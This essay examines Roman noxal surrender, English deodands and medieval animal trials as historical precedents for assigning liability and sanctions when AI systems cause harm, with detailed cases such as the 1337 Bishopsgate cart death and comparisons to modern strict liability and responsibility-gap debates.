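# Deodands, noxal surrender and animal trials as precedents for blaming machines

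## Background: laws that acted on the thing that did the harm

For much of European history, a court could act against a slave, animal or object that had caused a death or injury, whether or not any free person had done wrong. Under *noxal surrender*, a Roman owner could hand over the slave or animal that did harm instead of paying for the harm. In English law until 1846, a *deodand* was an animal or movable object that had caused a death, so the Crown took it or its value. An *animal trial* was a formal court proceeding with an animal as the accused, and the practice is best documented in France. These practices matter again because artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm that nobody intended, and some of the sanctions in use or under discussion, such as deletion, act on the AI system itself.

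### Three cases

In the Roman cases, the "thing" that did the harm was often a human being. If a slave stole a neighbour's silver, the neighbour could sue the slave's master, who could either pay the damages or hand the slave over. The jurist Gaius set out this rule around AD 160 in the *Fourth Commentary* of his textbook for students. He thought it unjust for a master to lose more than the slave's own body because of the slave's misconduct, and he applied the same reasoning to a son under his father's authority.

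In the English case, two carters were hurrying their empty carts out of London at dusk on 13 February 1337 when the wheels of one cart collapsed near Bishopsgate. The cart fell on a woman named Agnes de Cicestre and killed her at once. Its driver ran away, though nobody suspected him of malice. The jurors then valued everything he had left behind, according to the coroner's roll as quoted in *Today (February 13) in London History*, a page by the tour company London Walks. They valued the cart at 6 shillings and 8 pence, the three horses at 10, 6 and 4 shillings (the cheapest was blind in both eyes), and some old sacks and candles at 16½ pence. One of the sheriffs had to account for the total, 28 shillings and a halfpenny. A labourer earning £2 a year, the figure London Walks gives for 1300, would have needed more than eight months to earn that much.

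In 1494, near Clermont in France, officers arrested a young pig. Witnesses testified that on Easter morning it had entered a house and eaten the face and neck of a baby alone in its cradle. The judge ordered the executioner to hang the pig on a wooden gibbet, "to the end that an example may be made and justice maintained". *Bugs and Beasts Before the Law* (Humphrey, 2011) takes the case from a 1906 collection by E. P. Evans, which has more than two hundred like it. Historians still rely heavily on Evans's collection but have found it doubtful in places.

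### Who received the thing or the money

| Regime | Rough dates | Who received the thing or the money |
|---|---|---|
| Noxal surrender | About 450 BC to at least the AD 530s | The injured person |
| Deodand | By the 1230s, until 1846 | The Crown, or whoever held the Crown's right |
| Animal trials | 1200s to 1800s | Nobody; the authorities paid an executioner |

Gaius traced the noxal action for theft back to the Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest written code. W. W. Buckland, in *The Slave as Man*, a 1908 chapter on wrongs committed by slaves, accepted the view that noxal liability grew out of private vengeance. On this view, money was at first a payment that an injured man agreed to accept for giving up his revenge. Later he could demand it as a right, though the owner could still surrender the slave instead.

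The English victim's family had no such claim. In a mid-1230s case from the London records printed as *Crown Pleas*, an infant named Richard died after falling from a wooden step, the judgment was misadventure, and the sheriffs had to answer for the step's value of 12 pence. "Deodand" comes from the Latin for "to be given to God", and in theory the king's almoner spent the proceeds on charity. *Carts, Ships, and Trains* (Butler 2020) describes cases in which the property went to others. In 1281 the king gave a London friary a forfeited cart with its four horses and its load of wool and cheese. In 1313 a servant drowned near Ely with £50 of his master's money sewn into his shirt, and the bishop's officers took the money as a deodand until the king ordered its return. Butler calls this a false claim because coins do not make a man lose his footing in the dark, but a reader of the essay replied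 that £50 in silver was heavy enough to drown him.

An animal trial cost the authorities money. The Independent's *From feral hogs to the sow of Falaise* translates a receipt of January 1386 from the hangman of Falaise, in Normandy, for his payment for dragging and hanging a sow that had fatally injured a three-month-old boy. The receipt is the only record of the execution, so nobody knows whether the boy's father got anything from the sow's owner.

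### Five acts that look alike

Arguments about sanctions on AI often borrow from these cases without separating what the authorities were doing in each.

*Forfeiting* a thing transfers it, or its value, from the owner to the state. The thing usually survives and is used again, as the friars' cart presumably was. *Surrendering* it to the victim also ends the owner's title, but gives the victim something of value or something on which to take revenge.

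To *punish* is to impose a penalty as condemnation of a wrong, which requires an accused who could have been innocent. Humphrey gives the example of a French court that in 1457 condemned a sow to hang for murder. Her six piglets were found stained with blood, but the court acquitted them because they were very young and there was no other evidence against them. A sheriff collecting a forfeiture would not have considered their age.

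People who *destroy a thing because it is dangerous* act on a prediction that it will do harm. The Independent discusses the sow of Falaise alongside a present-day argument for shooting feral hogs. Someone can shoot a wild pig to protect children without a verdict, even if the pig has not hurt anyone yet. People confuse this with the hanging of the sow because both acts kill the animal.

*Repairing or withdrawing* a thing deals with the defect. A wheelwright could have mended the Bishopsgate cart. Regulators today use a *recall* to take back, disable or fix products already in use, and a *withdrawal* to stop further supply. The owner may keep title and end up with a working product.

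A court might order a company to delete an AI model as a penalty, as a safety measure, or to take away something the company built unlawfully. The order could be worded the same way in each case, but the court would need different evidence to justify it, such as proof of future danger for a safety measure or proof of a past wrong for a penalty.

### Persons, things and liability

A *legal person* is anyone or anything that can own property, sue, be sued and owe damages. Human beings are legal persons, and so are companies, which the law creates. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) surveys the law on AI systems and finds that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the question treats them as objects. According to the paper, when an object causes harm, modern law either traces the harm to a person or calls it an act of God, for which nobody is liable.

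Under *fault liability*, that person has to pay only if they were careless or meant the harm, while under *strict liability* they have to pay whether or not they were careless. If the Bishopsgate accident came before a modern court, an owner who knew that the wheel was cracking would owe damages under either rule. An owner whose wheelwright had passed the wheel as sound that morning would owe them only under strict liability, which Alexander and colleagues cite as the rule for harm by owned animals.

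An *action in rem* is a lawsuit brought against a thing, such as a ship, instead of a person. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), for example, the wine was the named defendant, but nobody was blaming it. Such an action lets a court decide who may keep goods within its reach when the owner is absent or unknown, and the ruling binds everyone with an interest in them. Alexander and colleagues report a suggestion that the action in rem descends from the deodand. They also write that medieval Europeans sometimes believed that an evil spirit inhabited a harmful object, and gave the object the status of a legal subject. That is hard to reconcile with the English cases here, since the Bishopsgate jurors treated the cart as an item to price, and none of the deodands that Butler describes involves a spirit.

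### Why an AI system makes blame hard to place

The AI systems discussed here run on a *model*, which consists of *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy it exactly, so deleting one copy leaves every other copy working. Slaves, pigs and carts could not be copied this way. The *developer* builds the model, the *deployer* offers it to others or puts it to work, and the *user* gives it instructions. One company can fill more than one of these roles.

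An *AI agent* is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) gives the example of an agent that books the train from Paris to London, where earlier systems would only have recommended one. Such an agent follows the developer's standing instructions as well as the user's request, and it can hire strangers. Krook quotes a post on RentAHuman, a site where agents hire people for errands, seeking someone to meet a man named David at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. Krook is concerned that a person could run an errand that is one step of a crime without knowing about the rest.

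In 2004 Andreas Matthias coined the term *responsibility gap* for the difficulty of deciding who is to blame when a machine that learns does harm. Manufacturers have traditionally answered for defects in their products, Matthias argued, but such a machine can behave in ways its manufacturer can neither foresee nor control. Society must then ban the machine or accept that no one is responsible for what it does. Krook extends the argument to the user, who could not predict the act either, and to the system itself, which is not a legal person and has no guilty mind that a criminal court would recognise. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues more narrowly that rules holding one party responsible for another's wrong usually require proof of a mental state, such as knowledge, and that an agent's independent action leaves the person too far removed from the harm for this to be proved.

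The gap is smaller than this suggests, at least for compensation. Strict liability does not depend on foresight, so a legislature can settle who compensates the victim by naming a payer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an agent cannot owe anything, so its duty must move to someone else, and that a court would probably treat the agent as the deployer's instrument. *Operational Agency* also offers a way around the difficulty it raises. If a developer builds a system with a high-risk design, the later harm is the very risk the developer created, and the system's action does not break the chain of causation. Legislators have been slower, and in February 2025 the European Commission announced that it was withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made some claims over AI harm easier to prove.

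Finding the responsible person is a separate problem. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compared the rules of six open-source software projects, which accept code from volunteers, and found that only two covered code from an agent acting on its own. One of these, matplotlib, could reject an agent's submission under an existing ban. SymPy, another of the six, had no such rule; someone proposed one in February 2026, but by early May the project had closed the proposal without adopting it. The same study holds that the EU's AI Act cannot resolve a case in which the deployer is itself an agent. But the Act defines a deployer as a person or an organisation, so somebody must have set the agent running, though the volunteers may have no way to find out who. Even when the owner is known, it may be unclear who is at fault. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent acting on a request from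 someone other than its owner, and leaves open whether the fault lies with that person, the owner or the organisation that deployed the agent.

Stichus's master could not have predicted the theft either, but Roman law still held him liable for it, up to the value of the slave. Rules about payment do not give people who want to see someone punished a fitting target. Philosophers call this lack the *retribution gap*.

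### Five questions for any such rule

A rule that acts on the thing can do one job well and fail at the others, so it helps to ask about each separately:

1. Does the rule compensate the victim?
2. Does it deter someone who could have prevented the harm?
3. Does it stop a repetition?
4. Does it establish what happened?
5. Does it express condemnation of the right party?

In the Bishopsgate case, the coroner's roll mentions no payment to Agnes's family. An owner who stood to lose a cart and three horses had a reason to check the wheels, but he would have lost them even if no inspection could have found the fault. If the driver did not own the cart, the rule gave him no reason to slow down. Appraising the cart did not make the street safer either. An ordinance that London adopted later in the century probably did more, because it forbade carters to drive faster empty than loaded, and the carts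 in 1337 were empty and driven in a hurry.

The inquest did better at establishing what happened. According to London Walks, these juries usually had between 12 and about 50 people, drawn from the ward where the victim died and nearby wards. The jury's account of the hour, the place and the broken wheels is nearly all that anyone now knows about Agnes. Humphrey thinks animal trials met a related need by turning frightening accidents into crimes, which made the world seem lawful. That may explain why people wanted the trials, but it doesn't show that the courts got the facts right.

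The Bishopsgate jurors condemned nobody, but the judge at Clermont condemned a pig, declaring his "detestation and horror" of the crime. The sentence that Humphrey quotes does not mention whoever had let the pig wander into a house where a baby lay alone.

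## Noxal surrender: hand over the wrongdoer or pay

If a mule kicked someone or a slave robbed them, the victim could bring a *noxal action* (from *noxa*, harm) against the owner, who had to hand over the wrongdoer or pay. Roman courts did not try the animal itself. Most of the people handed over were slaves, but for centuries a father could also hand over his child.

The rules survive mainly in three works. The earliest is Gaius's textbook, *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*. The longest is the Digest, a collection of excerpts from earlier jurists that the emperor Justinian issued in the 530s. Scott translated it in *The Digest or Pandects* (1932). Justinian also issued a textbook, which Moyle translated in *The Institutes of Justinian* (1913).

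### From the wrong to the surrender

Suppose a slave called Stichus set fire to a neighbour's store and destroyed goods worth 10,000 sesterces. The neighbour could not sue Stichus, because a slave could not be a defendant, so he sued whoever had Stichus in his power at the time of the suit. Gaius lists four wrongs that supported such a claim: theft, robbery, damage to property, and outrage, which covered assaults and insults.

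An owner who did not want to fight the case could hand Stichus over at the start. If he fought and lost, the judge set the damages, and the owner chose between paying them and giving up the slave. The damages could be higher than the loss. In Moyle's text, the penalty for theft is twice the value of the goods, or four times if the thief was caught in the act, whether the thief was a slave or free.

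Surrender made the neighbour the permanent owner. He could put Stichus to work or take revenge on him. Brtko (2025), in *Noxae deditio delikventného otroka v prameňoch rímskeho práva*, thinks the neighbour's most important gain was control of the slave, in law and in fact. Stichus's only way to gain his freedom was to find enough money to compensate his new master in full. He could then ask the praetor, the magistrate in charge of the courts, to free him, and the master could not refuse.

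An owner had to hand over the whole slave. If a slave had two masters and only one was willing to give him up, that one had to pay the entire sum and then pursue his partner for a share. If several victims had claims, the slave went to whoever won judgment first, even if someone else had sued first. The praetor would not let the later winners enforce their judgments against the former owner.

### Liability that follows the wrongdoer

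The claim followed the slave or animal that did the harm (in Latin, *noxa caput sequitur*). If the master sold Stichus after the fire, the neighbour sued the buyer, and if the master freed him, the neighbour sued Stichus himself. Gaius adds that when a free man did harm and later became a slave, his new master faced a noxal action.

Although the buyer had no chance to prevent the fire, he could pass the loss back to the seller if he could still find him. As Klausberger explains in *Actio de Pauperie* (2025), the jurists treated a slave who carried such a claim as defective goods, and the buyer could return him or recover part of the price. The victim did not have to find out who had owned the slave on the day of the fire.

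The neighbour lost his claim if he bought Stichus, because nobody could sue himself. Gaius's school of lawyers thought the claim was gone for good, while a rival school thought it revived if he later sold Stichus. Justinian's textbook follows Gaius's school.

A claim could also end if the wrongdoer died. If an animal died before *joinder of issue*, the stage at which the two sides fixed the question for the judge, the victim got nothing. If someone killed it after that stage, the owner could no longer surrender it and had to either pay in full or transfer his own claim against the killer to the victim.

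### How an owner lost the choice

A man who denied in court that an animal was his had to pay the full sum if the victim proved that it was. Slave owners ran a similar risk. If an owner denied having the slave, the victim could either make him swear that he did not have the slave and had not got rid of the slave by fraud, or sue for the full sum with no option of surrender. A victim who sued this way lost the case if he could not prove his claim. The owner could withdraw his denial until joinder of issue.

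A master who knew of the wrong and could have stopped it was also liable in full. The early third-century jurist Ulpian reasoned that such a master had committed the wrong himself. His contemporary Paulus imagined a master who watches from across a river as his slave does harm against his wishes. Because that master could not intervene, he could still choose between handing over the slave and paying. A master who could have intervened remained liable even if he later sold or freed the slave, or the slave died, but the master's heir was not liable.

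In Scott's translation, a victim who accused the master of knowing about the wrong and lost could not then bring an ordinary noxal claim, but he could switch to one while the first trial was still going on.

These rules on knowledge were not part of the original law. Ulpian reports the opinion of Celsus, an earlier jurist, that under the Twelve Tables the owner could surrender the slave even if he had known of the wrong. The *lex Aquilia*, a statute on damage to property passed roughly two centuries later, made such an owner fully liable. Celsus explained that the later law excused the slave because he would have died for disobeying, and held his master liable instead. Ulpian thought this was right for a slave acting on orders, but he did not see why it should excuse one whose master had merely failed to stop him.

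### Animals and *pauperies*

To win a noxal action over a slave, the victim had to show that the slave had committed a wrong such as theft. Ulpian reasoned that an animal cannot commit a legal wrong because it "is deficient in reason", so he defined *pauperies* as damage that an animal does without one. The owner was therefore strictly liable, but only for some accidents. Ulpian's general test was whether a fierce animal had caused damage "contrary to its nature".

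| What happened | Who was liable |
|---|---|
| A horse with a habit of kicking kicks someone | The owner, who could surrender the horse |
| A man pats a horse and it kicks him | The owner, who could surrender the horse |
| A mule throws its load on someone because the driver overloaded it | The driver, for carelessness |
| A dog breaks away from its handler, and someone else could have held it | The handler |
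| Someone wounds a horse and it kicks out in pain | The person who wounded it |
| One animal provokes another into doing damage | The owner of the animal that started it |
| A man running from a magistrate enters a shop and a dog bites him | Nobody, according to some jurists, unless the dog was loose |
| A bear escapes and does damage | Nobody, under this action |

Klausberger takes "nature" to mean the tameness people expect of farm animals. On this reading, a horse that kicks out of habit is acting against its nature. He thinks the jurists were asking where the danger came from. If it came from the animal alone, the owner was liable. If a blow or a careless driver set the animal off, the person responsible for that was liable instead, and could not surrender the animal to avoid paying.

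Other scholars think the jurists were looking for something like fault in the animal. A ruling by Quintus Mucius, who lived about three centuries before Ulpian, seems to support them. When two rams or bulls fought and one died, the dead animal's owner had a claim only if it had not been the aggressor, which sounds like a ruling on self-defence. Klausberger replies that the ruling only traces the danger to its source, and Ulpian's remark about reason supports him, at least for Ulpian's time.

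The weakness of noxal surrender was that it left out the most dangerous animals. A man owned a wild animal only while he held it, so once a bear escaped, there was no owner to sue, and anyone who killed it could keep the carcass. Ulpian also excluded wild beasts more generally, reasoning that ferocity was natural to them.

The aediles, the magistrates who looked after streets and markets, partly filled the gap. They forbade people to keep dogs, boars, bears or lions near a public road. If such an animal injured a free person, the judge could award whatever sum seemed fair, and for any other damage the penalty was double the loss. Klausberger adds that the edict applied to the animal's keeper, even if someone else owned it, and that the keeper could not avoid payment by handing over the animal.

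### What the choice cost each side

An owner who still had the choice would presumably take the cheaper course. If D is the damages and V is the value of the slave, then:

owner's cost = the smaller of D and V

In the case of the fire, D is 10,000. The outcome depends on what Stichus would fetch.

| Value of the slave | What the owner does | Owner's cost | What the neighbour receives | Loss left with the neighbour |
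|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Surrenders him | 4,000 | A slave worth 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 15,000 | Pays | 10,000 | 10,000 in money | Nothing |

The fire and the burned goods are the same in both cases. Klausberger finds two flaws in noxal surrender. It did not help the owner when a valuable animal caused minor damage, and it left the victim undercompensated when a nearly worthless animal caused serious harm. Only the second seems a real defect, since an owner who pays 10,000 for 10,000 of damage has not overpaid.

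The limit also affected how much an owner had reason to spend on preventing harm. Suppose Stichus has a one in ten chance each year of starting such a fire, and a watchman who would prevent it costs 600 a year. The watchman prevents an average of 1,000 of damage a year, so he is worth hiring. If Stichus is worth 15,000, his owner expects to save the full 1,000 and hires the watchman. If Stichus is worth 4,000, his owner expects to save only 400 and does not hire the watchman.

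The rule on knowledge corrected some of this, because a master who knew about the fire beforehand and let it happen owed the full 10,000. But a master who didn't know still had limited liability, no matter how little he had tried to find out what his slaves were doing. The gap was smaller with animals, because a careless driver or handler was personally liable for all the damage, even if the mule was worth very little.

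The limit protected owners less when a slave did wrong repeatedly. An owner who paid 10,000 to keep a slave worth 15,000 was still liable for the next fire, so two fires could cost him 20,000. If both neighbours sued before he had paid either, he could give up the slave and lose only 15,000. When slaves stole as a group, a separate rule limited their victim to what he could have recovered if a single free man had committed the theft.

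Any cap on damages, including those now under discussion for AI systems, involves a similar trade-off. The Roman cap was odd because it depended on the wrongdoer's price. That price had little to do with how much harm he could do, since a worn-out slave could burn down a store as easily as a skilled one.

Surrender also did little to prevent further harm. A victim who accepted a kicking horse became its owner and could be sued if it kicked someone else.

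### Revenge or fairness?

Gaius defended the limit as fairness to the owner. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought this reversed the historical order. In *Early Forms of Liability*, the first lecture of his book *The Common Law* (1881), he argued that surrender came first. The victim wanted the offender handed over for revenge, and the owner paid to buy off the victim.

Holmes argued that the law aimed at revenge, because several of its rules make little sense if the aim was to hold owners responsible. The victim sued whoever owned the animal at the time of the suit, even though that person might never have been able to control it. The owner of an escaped bear was not liable. In the oldest law, if Celsus was right, it made no difference whether a master knew of his slave's wrongdoing. Holmes also cited a damaged passage in which Gaius allows an owner to satisfy the judgment with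 the body of a slave who has died a natural death, which would have been of little use as compensation. When an ox pulled a wagon over someone, the owner surrendered the ox and kept the wagon. This also fits revenge, since it is easier to hate an ox than a wagon.

The wording of the Twelve Tables, as Ulpian reports it, also supports this, because it names surrender first and payment as the alternative. Klausberger compares it with a law attributed to Solon of Athens, which required the owner of a dog that bit someone to hand the dog over to the victim with a collar and a cord. The owner paid nothing, so the victim could have gained little except the chance to punish the dog.

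None of this is direct proof. Ulpian wrote more than six centuries after the Twelve Tables, and the report of Solon's law comes from Plutarch, who lived even longer after Solon. Klausberger accepts that Roman law moved from revenge to compensation, but concedes that no direct Roman evidence shows a time when the animal itself was liable. Holmes's theory is also strained. He held that revenge implies blame, and remarked that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked", yet his victims take revenge on oxen and, in ancient Greece, on trees. He answers that early peoples, like children, thought of such things as persons. That is plausible, but it rests on general psychology and is weak evidence about Rome in particular.

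Buckland, in *The Slave as Man*, agrees with Holmes about the origin, but finds that the classical jurists show no sign of knowing it and that their rulings do not depend on it. On this view, surrender arose for the reason Holmes gives, but lawyers went on using it because of the rationale found in Gaius. The evidence fits this fairly well. A rule designed from the start to protect innocent owners would have no reason to make a buyer liable, yet this one did, and the jurists had to make up for it by giving him a claim against the seller.

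As a justification, though, Gaius's argument leaves out the neighbour, who was just as innocent as the owner and did not benefit from the slave's work. Klausberger thinks this benefit was the reason owners were liable at all. If so, it is hard to see why their liability should have stopped at the price of the slave.

### The end of surrender

In Gaius's day a father could still hand over his son by *mancipation*, a ceremonial form of sale. Under the Twelve Tables a son left his father's power only after three such sales, and one school of lawyers required all three for noxal surrender. Gaius and his school thought one was enough.

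By the 530s the practice of surrendering children had gone out of use. Justinian's textbook, in Moyle's translation, says that the feeling of modern times "has rightly rebelled against such inhumanity". Its reasons mostly concern the father, who would suffer even more than the son he gave up. For a daughter, the objection was decency. It helped that victims could sue the son himself, which they could not do with a slave. If the son lost, his father was also liable, up to the value of the *peculium*, the property the father allowed him to manage.

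Justinian's lawyers did not extend this sympathy to slaves. The same chapter of the textbook calls the surrender of slaves a principle based on "most excellent reason".

Surrender gave way to personal liability in other areas. Once the *lex Aquilia* was in force, a master could owe full damages for a wrong he knew about, and so could someone who overloaded a mule. Later, shipowners and innkeepers became liable for wrongs their staff, whether free or enslaved, committed on board or in the inn, even if the owner or innkeeper knew nothing about them. Some jurists said the employer had been careless to hire bad men. Holmes thought the real reason was that customers had to place unusual trust in these businesses.

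Holmes traced employers' modern liability to this rule. If a baker's driver runs someone down while making deliveries, the baker has to pay, however carefully he chose the driver, and he cannot hand the driver over instead. But American shipowners regained something like the Roman choice. An 1851 act of Congress, still in force when Holmes wrote, let them surrender the ship and the freight it was earning in most cases of loss at sea, and owe nothing more.

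## The deodand: forfeiting what moved to a death

On 18 August 1272 William le Cupere climbed Cauldwell church in Bedford to do some work there. He noticed two pigeons in the belfry, went up inside to look for them, fell through an opening and died the next day. The inquest jurors called his death misadventure, declared the ladder he had climbed a deodand and valued it at 6 pence.

Kirton-Darling points out in *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* that the ladder seems to have played no part in the fall. A Roman lawyer would have found the verdict odd for another reason, since noxal actions covered only slaves, children and animals. In England almost any animal or movable object could be a deodand, including a pot of scalding water or a hen that started a house fire.

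### From the body to the payment

To hold an inquest on a body, the coroner, a county officer who kept the Crown's records of crimes and sudden deaths, called together a jury of local men. They viewed the body, decided how the person had died and said whether a thing or an animal had caused the death. If one had, they put a price on it.

The price of the forfeited object often mattered more than the object itself. According to Butler, jurors knew that the escheator, who collected property due to the Crown, found it easier to get money from the owner than to take away a cart. In London a sheriff was accountable for the sum. Elsewhere officials may have been able to collect it from the neighbours. Kirton-Darling finds that the sources disagree on whether an owner had a right to pay and keep the object, a choice that a Roman owner normally had.

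The proceeds then went to the king's almoner, unless the king had granted the right to deodands in that place to a lord, a bishop, an abbey or a town. Anyone else who took a deodand could be fined, as the prior of Cauldwell was for taking the ladder without a warrant.

Owners rarely appealed, but they could beg the king for mercy. William le Roter of Shrewsbury sent a servant to collect brushwood in the forest. The cart broke open during loading, the wood killed the servant, and officials seized the cart and horses, worth 33 shillings and a penny. William pleaded that he had nothing else to support his wife and children, and in September 1275 the king gave everything back. In 1299 Robert Gerodonis recovered a horse by arguing that his drowned servant had been foolish to water it in such a deep part of the Thames.

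Some owners fled with the deodand rather than surrender it. In 1285 the earl of Lincoln fled with a forfeited horse worth 40 marks (£26 13s. 4d.), and had to pay its full price plus a fine. In 1367 a clerk drowned when a ship overturned in a storm at night. The owner fled with the ship, so the jurors valued it at 20 shillings without knowing whether anyone would find it.

### The standing and the moving wagon

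How much an owner lost depended mainly on what had been moving. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* of the 1760s became the standard account of English law, gave the example of a man killed by a fall while climbing the wheel of a standing wagon. The owner forfeits only the wheel. If the wagon is rolling and the wheel runs over the man, the owner also forfeits the rest of the wagon and its load, because their weight made the wound worse. In practice, juries also declared the horses forfeit.

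The Bishopsgate prices illustrate the difference. The cart was worth 6 shillings and 8 pence, so even if one wheel made up half of that value, the owner would have lost 3 shillings and 4 pence if the man had fallen while the cart stood still. The cart was moving, and the jurors' total was more than eight times as much.

Whoever would receive the forfeited property had a reason to include as much as possible. The London friars' cart, for example, was worth 50 shillings with its horses, wool and cheese. Butler calls seizures like this a money grab and doubts that the goods had anything to do with the death, though on Blackstone's reasoning the cheese would count because it added weight. When a carter's servant from Gloucester fell under a wheel and died, an abbot seized the cart, eight horses and a tun of wine. The king ordered an inquest into which of these had caused the death, and wanted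 those for himself.

Jurors could also limit the forfeiture by finding that as little as possible had moved. When a cart ran over a child, one jury found that only the wheels had been moving, although the rest of the cart had presumably moved with them.

A deodand could not be something fixed to the owner's land, such as a building. After a fulling mill at Stoke Goldington killed William Wanter in 1377, the jurors declared forfeit only the part that had moved, valued at 3 shillings. Deaths at sea were supposed to bring no forfeiture, but deaths in fresh water could. Nothing was forfeited if the thing had been standing still and the victim was under 14.

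### Verdicts first, rules later

That is the law as lawyers eventually wrote it down. Verdicts often went another way:

| Year | The death | What the jurors named | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1272 | A workman falls through an opening in a belfry | The ladder he had climbed | 6 pence |
| 1336 | A drunken sailor slips while coming down from a mast | The rope | 10 shillings |
| 1377 | A mill kills a man | The moving part | 3 shillings |
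| 1378 | A manure heap collapses and throws a man into the Thames | The bottom of the heap | Nothing |
| 1386 | A boy has a seizure and falls from a ship | The rocks he hit | 4 pence |

The boy was Maynard Fanyeheline, a ten-year-old German living in the port of Boston, Lincolnshire. He was under 14 and the rocks were not moving, so by the later rule there should have been no deodand. Rocks are also fixed to the land, as was the stair in London from which William Bonefaunt fell, drunk and naked, when he went out to relieve himself. Jurors still valued the stair at 6 pence.

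In a 2005 article on how common-law rules come about, Anna Pervukhin argued that juries made the law of deodands case by case and that jurists later tried to find principles in the results. Jurists had little else to work with, because the first official text to mention deodands, from 1275–76, does not define them, no other statute addressed them until 1833, and few verdicts reached a higher court. Kirton-Darling finds Pervukhin's argument convincing and adds that there is little sign that juries felt bound by the principles after jurists wrote them down.

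Pervukhin traced the rule about children to William Staunford, a sixteenth-century judge who seems to have invented it by accident. Staunford found a pattern in the coroners' rolls and reported it as law, without firm judicial authority. The pattern probably arose because most young children died at home and jurors did not want to take property from grieving parents.

Her account explains the role of motion less well, because medieval jurors plainly knew that motion mattered. In the case of the sailor Elias Ide, they recorded that neither the ship nor anything on it except the rope had been moving. In the case of the manure heap, the dead man had been trying to untie a boat, and the jurors specified that the boat had not moved. They seem to have known the rule and looked for findings that would spare the boat. So the influence probably ran both ways, with jurors taking the language of motion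 from the law and jurists then basing finer distinctions on how jurors used it.

### The cost to shipping

A shipowner could lose a ship because one man fell off it, while a carter might lose a cart and team. The Commons, the elected members of Parliament, complained about this repeatedly. Their petition of January 1377, which survives in The National Archives as *Commons. King and Council. The commons state that it is the custom*, asked the king to stop these forfeitures because they were harming mariners and the navy. The answer on the document was that there should be no deodands at sea, but that in fresh water the king could decide whether to be merciful.

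The concession did not settle much. Edward III died that June, and in October the Commons told his successor, Richard II, that forfeitures had ruined many shipowners and left them too poor to build or repair ships. Richard replied that he would readily help owners who pleaded their own cases, "saving always his regality", meaning that he would keep the right and waive it when he chose. The National Archives also hold a similar petition from the king's "poor lieges", perhaps from 1378, with no answer on it.

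In 1381 the Commons complained about forfeitures at sea as well as in fresh water, which suggests that officials were ignoring the answer of January 1377. They warned that men had become reluctant to build new vessels and that the custom would destroy the fleet forever. Foreign merchants were also wary of trading in England, since their own countries had no such custom. Butler reports no answer to these complaints, but Parliament helped in one case two years later. A Hanseatic ship, the *Fredeland*, was anchored at Great Yarmouth when some men drifting carelessly in a boat at night ran onto its cable and drowned. Officials seized the ship and everything in it, but Parliament declared that they should not keep it.

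The petition of 1399 dealt with flat-bottomed boats on the Thames. If a broken rope or mast killed someone, the owner could forfeit the boat, so nobody dared build them, and food and other goods had become more expensive in London. According to Butler, the Crown did not respond.

The petitioners had an interest in making the problem sound bad, and they did not say how many ships they had lost. The fleet survived. But the mechanism they described is plausible, because a new ship put more money at risk than an old one whenever someone climbed the rigging.

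### The bane

Before the Norman Conquest, the English called a thing that killed someone the *bane*, or slayer, and its owner gave it to the dead person's family. The legal historians Frederick Pollock and Frederic Maitland thought that the owner made peace with the family by giving it up, and that the deodand was the old bane under a new name. On this view, which Holmes shared, the king had replaced the family as the recipient.

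Handing over the bane looks so much like noxal surrender that scholars often call it that. Hockstad (2023), in *Religious Reformation and the Law of Unnatural Death in England*, reports Stefan Jurasinski's argument that the custom may have come from Rome, although Anglo-Saxon laws otherwise show almost no Roman influence. But Roman law had no equivalent rule for objects, and the English custom seems to be older than any written statement of it. Two societies trying to prevent revenge killings could also have developed the same idea separately. The historian Geoffrey MacCormack concluded that the evidence does not allow a definite answer about the custom's origin.

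Even the step from bane to deodand is uncertain. Teresa Sutton, another historian, considers it "quite possible" that the deodand began as compensation and only gradually became a pure forfeiture. If so, that change harmed families more than any rule about motion did. They lost the thing and its price to the Crown, and they could not sue a careless owner, because at common law a negligence claim ended with the victim's death.

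### What was it for?

Officially the money was alms for the souls of the king, the dead person and all the king's subjects. People dreaded sudden death because they might die unprepared and go to hell. Blackstone thought the deodand was originally meant to atone for people who died suddenly, and that only an adult "who died in actual sin" needed this. That would explain why there was no deodand for a child who fell from a standing cart, but not why the owner forfeited a moving cart that killed a child. Alms for souls also can't explain why the practice continued for three centuries after the English Church gave up purgatory and prayers for the dead. Hockstad cites a view that it survived the Reformation because people could now defend it as a deterrent.

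Revenue better explains why kings refused to give up the deodand, although most of the sums in the table were so small that they would barely have paid for the clerk's time. Butler suggests that keeping the right to take property also let kings look merciful when they returned it, as with a poor man's cart or a foreign merchant's ship.

Several historians think that deodands also supported the bereaved. Coroners' rolls do not usually record where the money went, so this may have happened often or almost never. Kirton-Darling's definite examples of widows receiving deodands come from the 1820s and 1830s, so they are weak evidence for the fourteenth century. Some of the money went to other local needs, such as mending bridges and helping people with leprosy.

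Kirton-Darling also suggests that jurors used deodands as an informal penalty for unsafe conditions, and reads the Cauldwell case this way because the prior paid a fine. But the prior was fined for taking the ladder without a warrant, so the fine doesn't show that anyone blamed him for the fall. The sailor's rope is a better example. The jurors valued it at ten shillings, enough to buy a decent cow, and Butler wonders whether they were punishing the shipmaster for failing to supervise a drunken crew. If so, they made the sum reflect fault by deliberately overvaluing the rope. Butler also thinks that the city of London ended up with the whole ship, because it supplied the ship to the king for his war against France the next year. This is weak evidence, since a former sheriff still owned the ship.

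Hockstad treats the deodand as a practice of absolution. When a sudden death had no culprit, the living still had duties to the dead, who might come back angry if their families neglected them. They also owed God some atonement for what was close to a crime, even if nobody had committed one. Giving up the thing, or its price, fulfilled these obligations.

This idea makes sense of the tiny valuations. Jurors who wanted to raise money or support a family would not have chosen rocks worth 4 pence when they could have chosen a ship, but 4 pence might be enough for a ritual. However, Hockstad's evidence comes mostly from beliefs about funerals, wills and ghosts, and hardly any of it comes from inquests. Jurors who wanted to save the shipowner from ruin would also have returned the same verdict. The people involved probably never agreed on a purpose, and the lack of a definition suited both a king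 who wanted the income and a jury that wanted to let a neighbour off lightly.

### What it achieved

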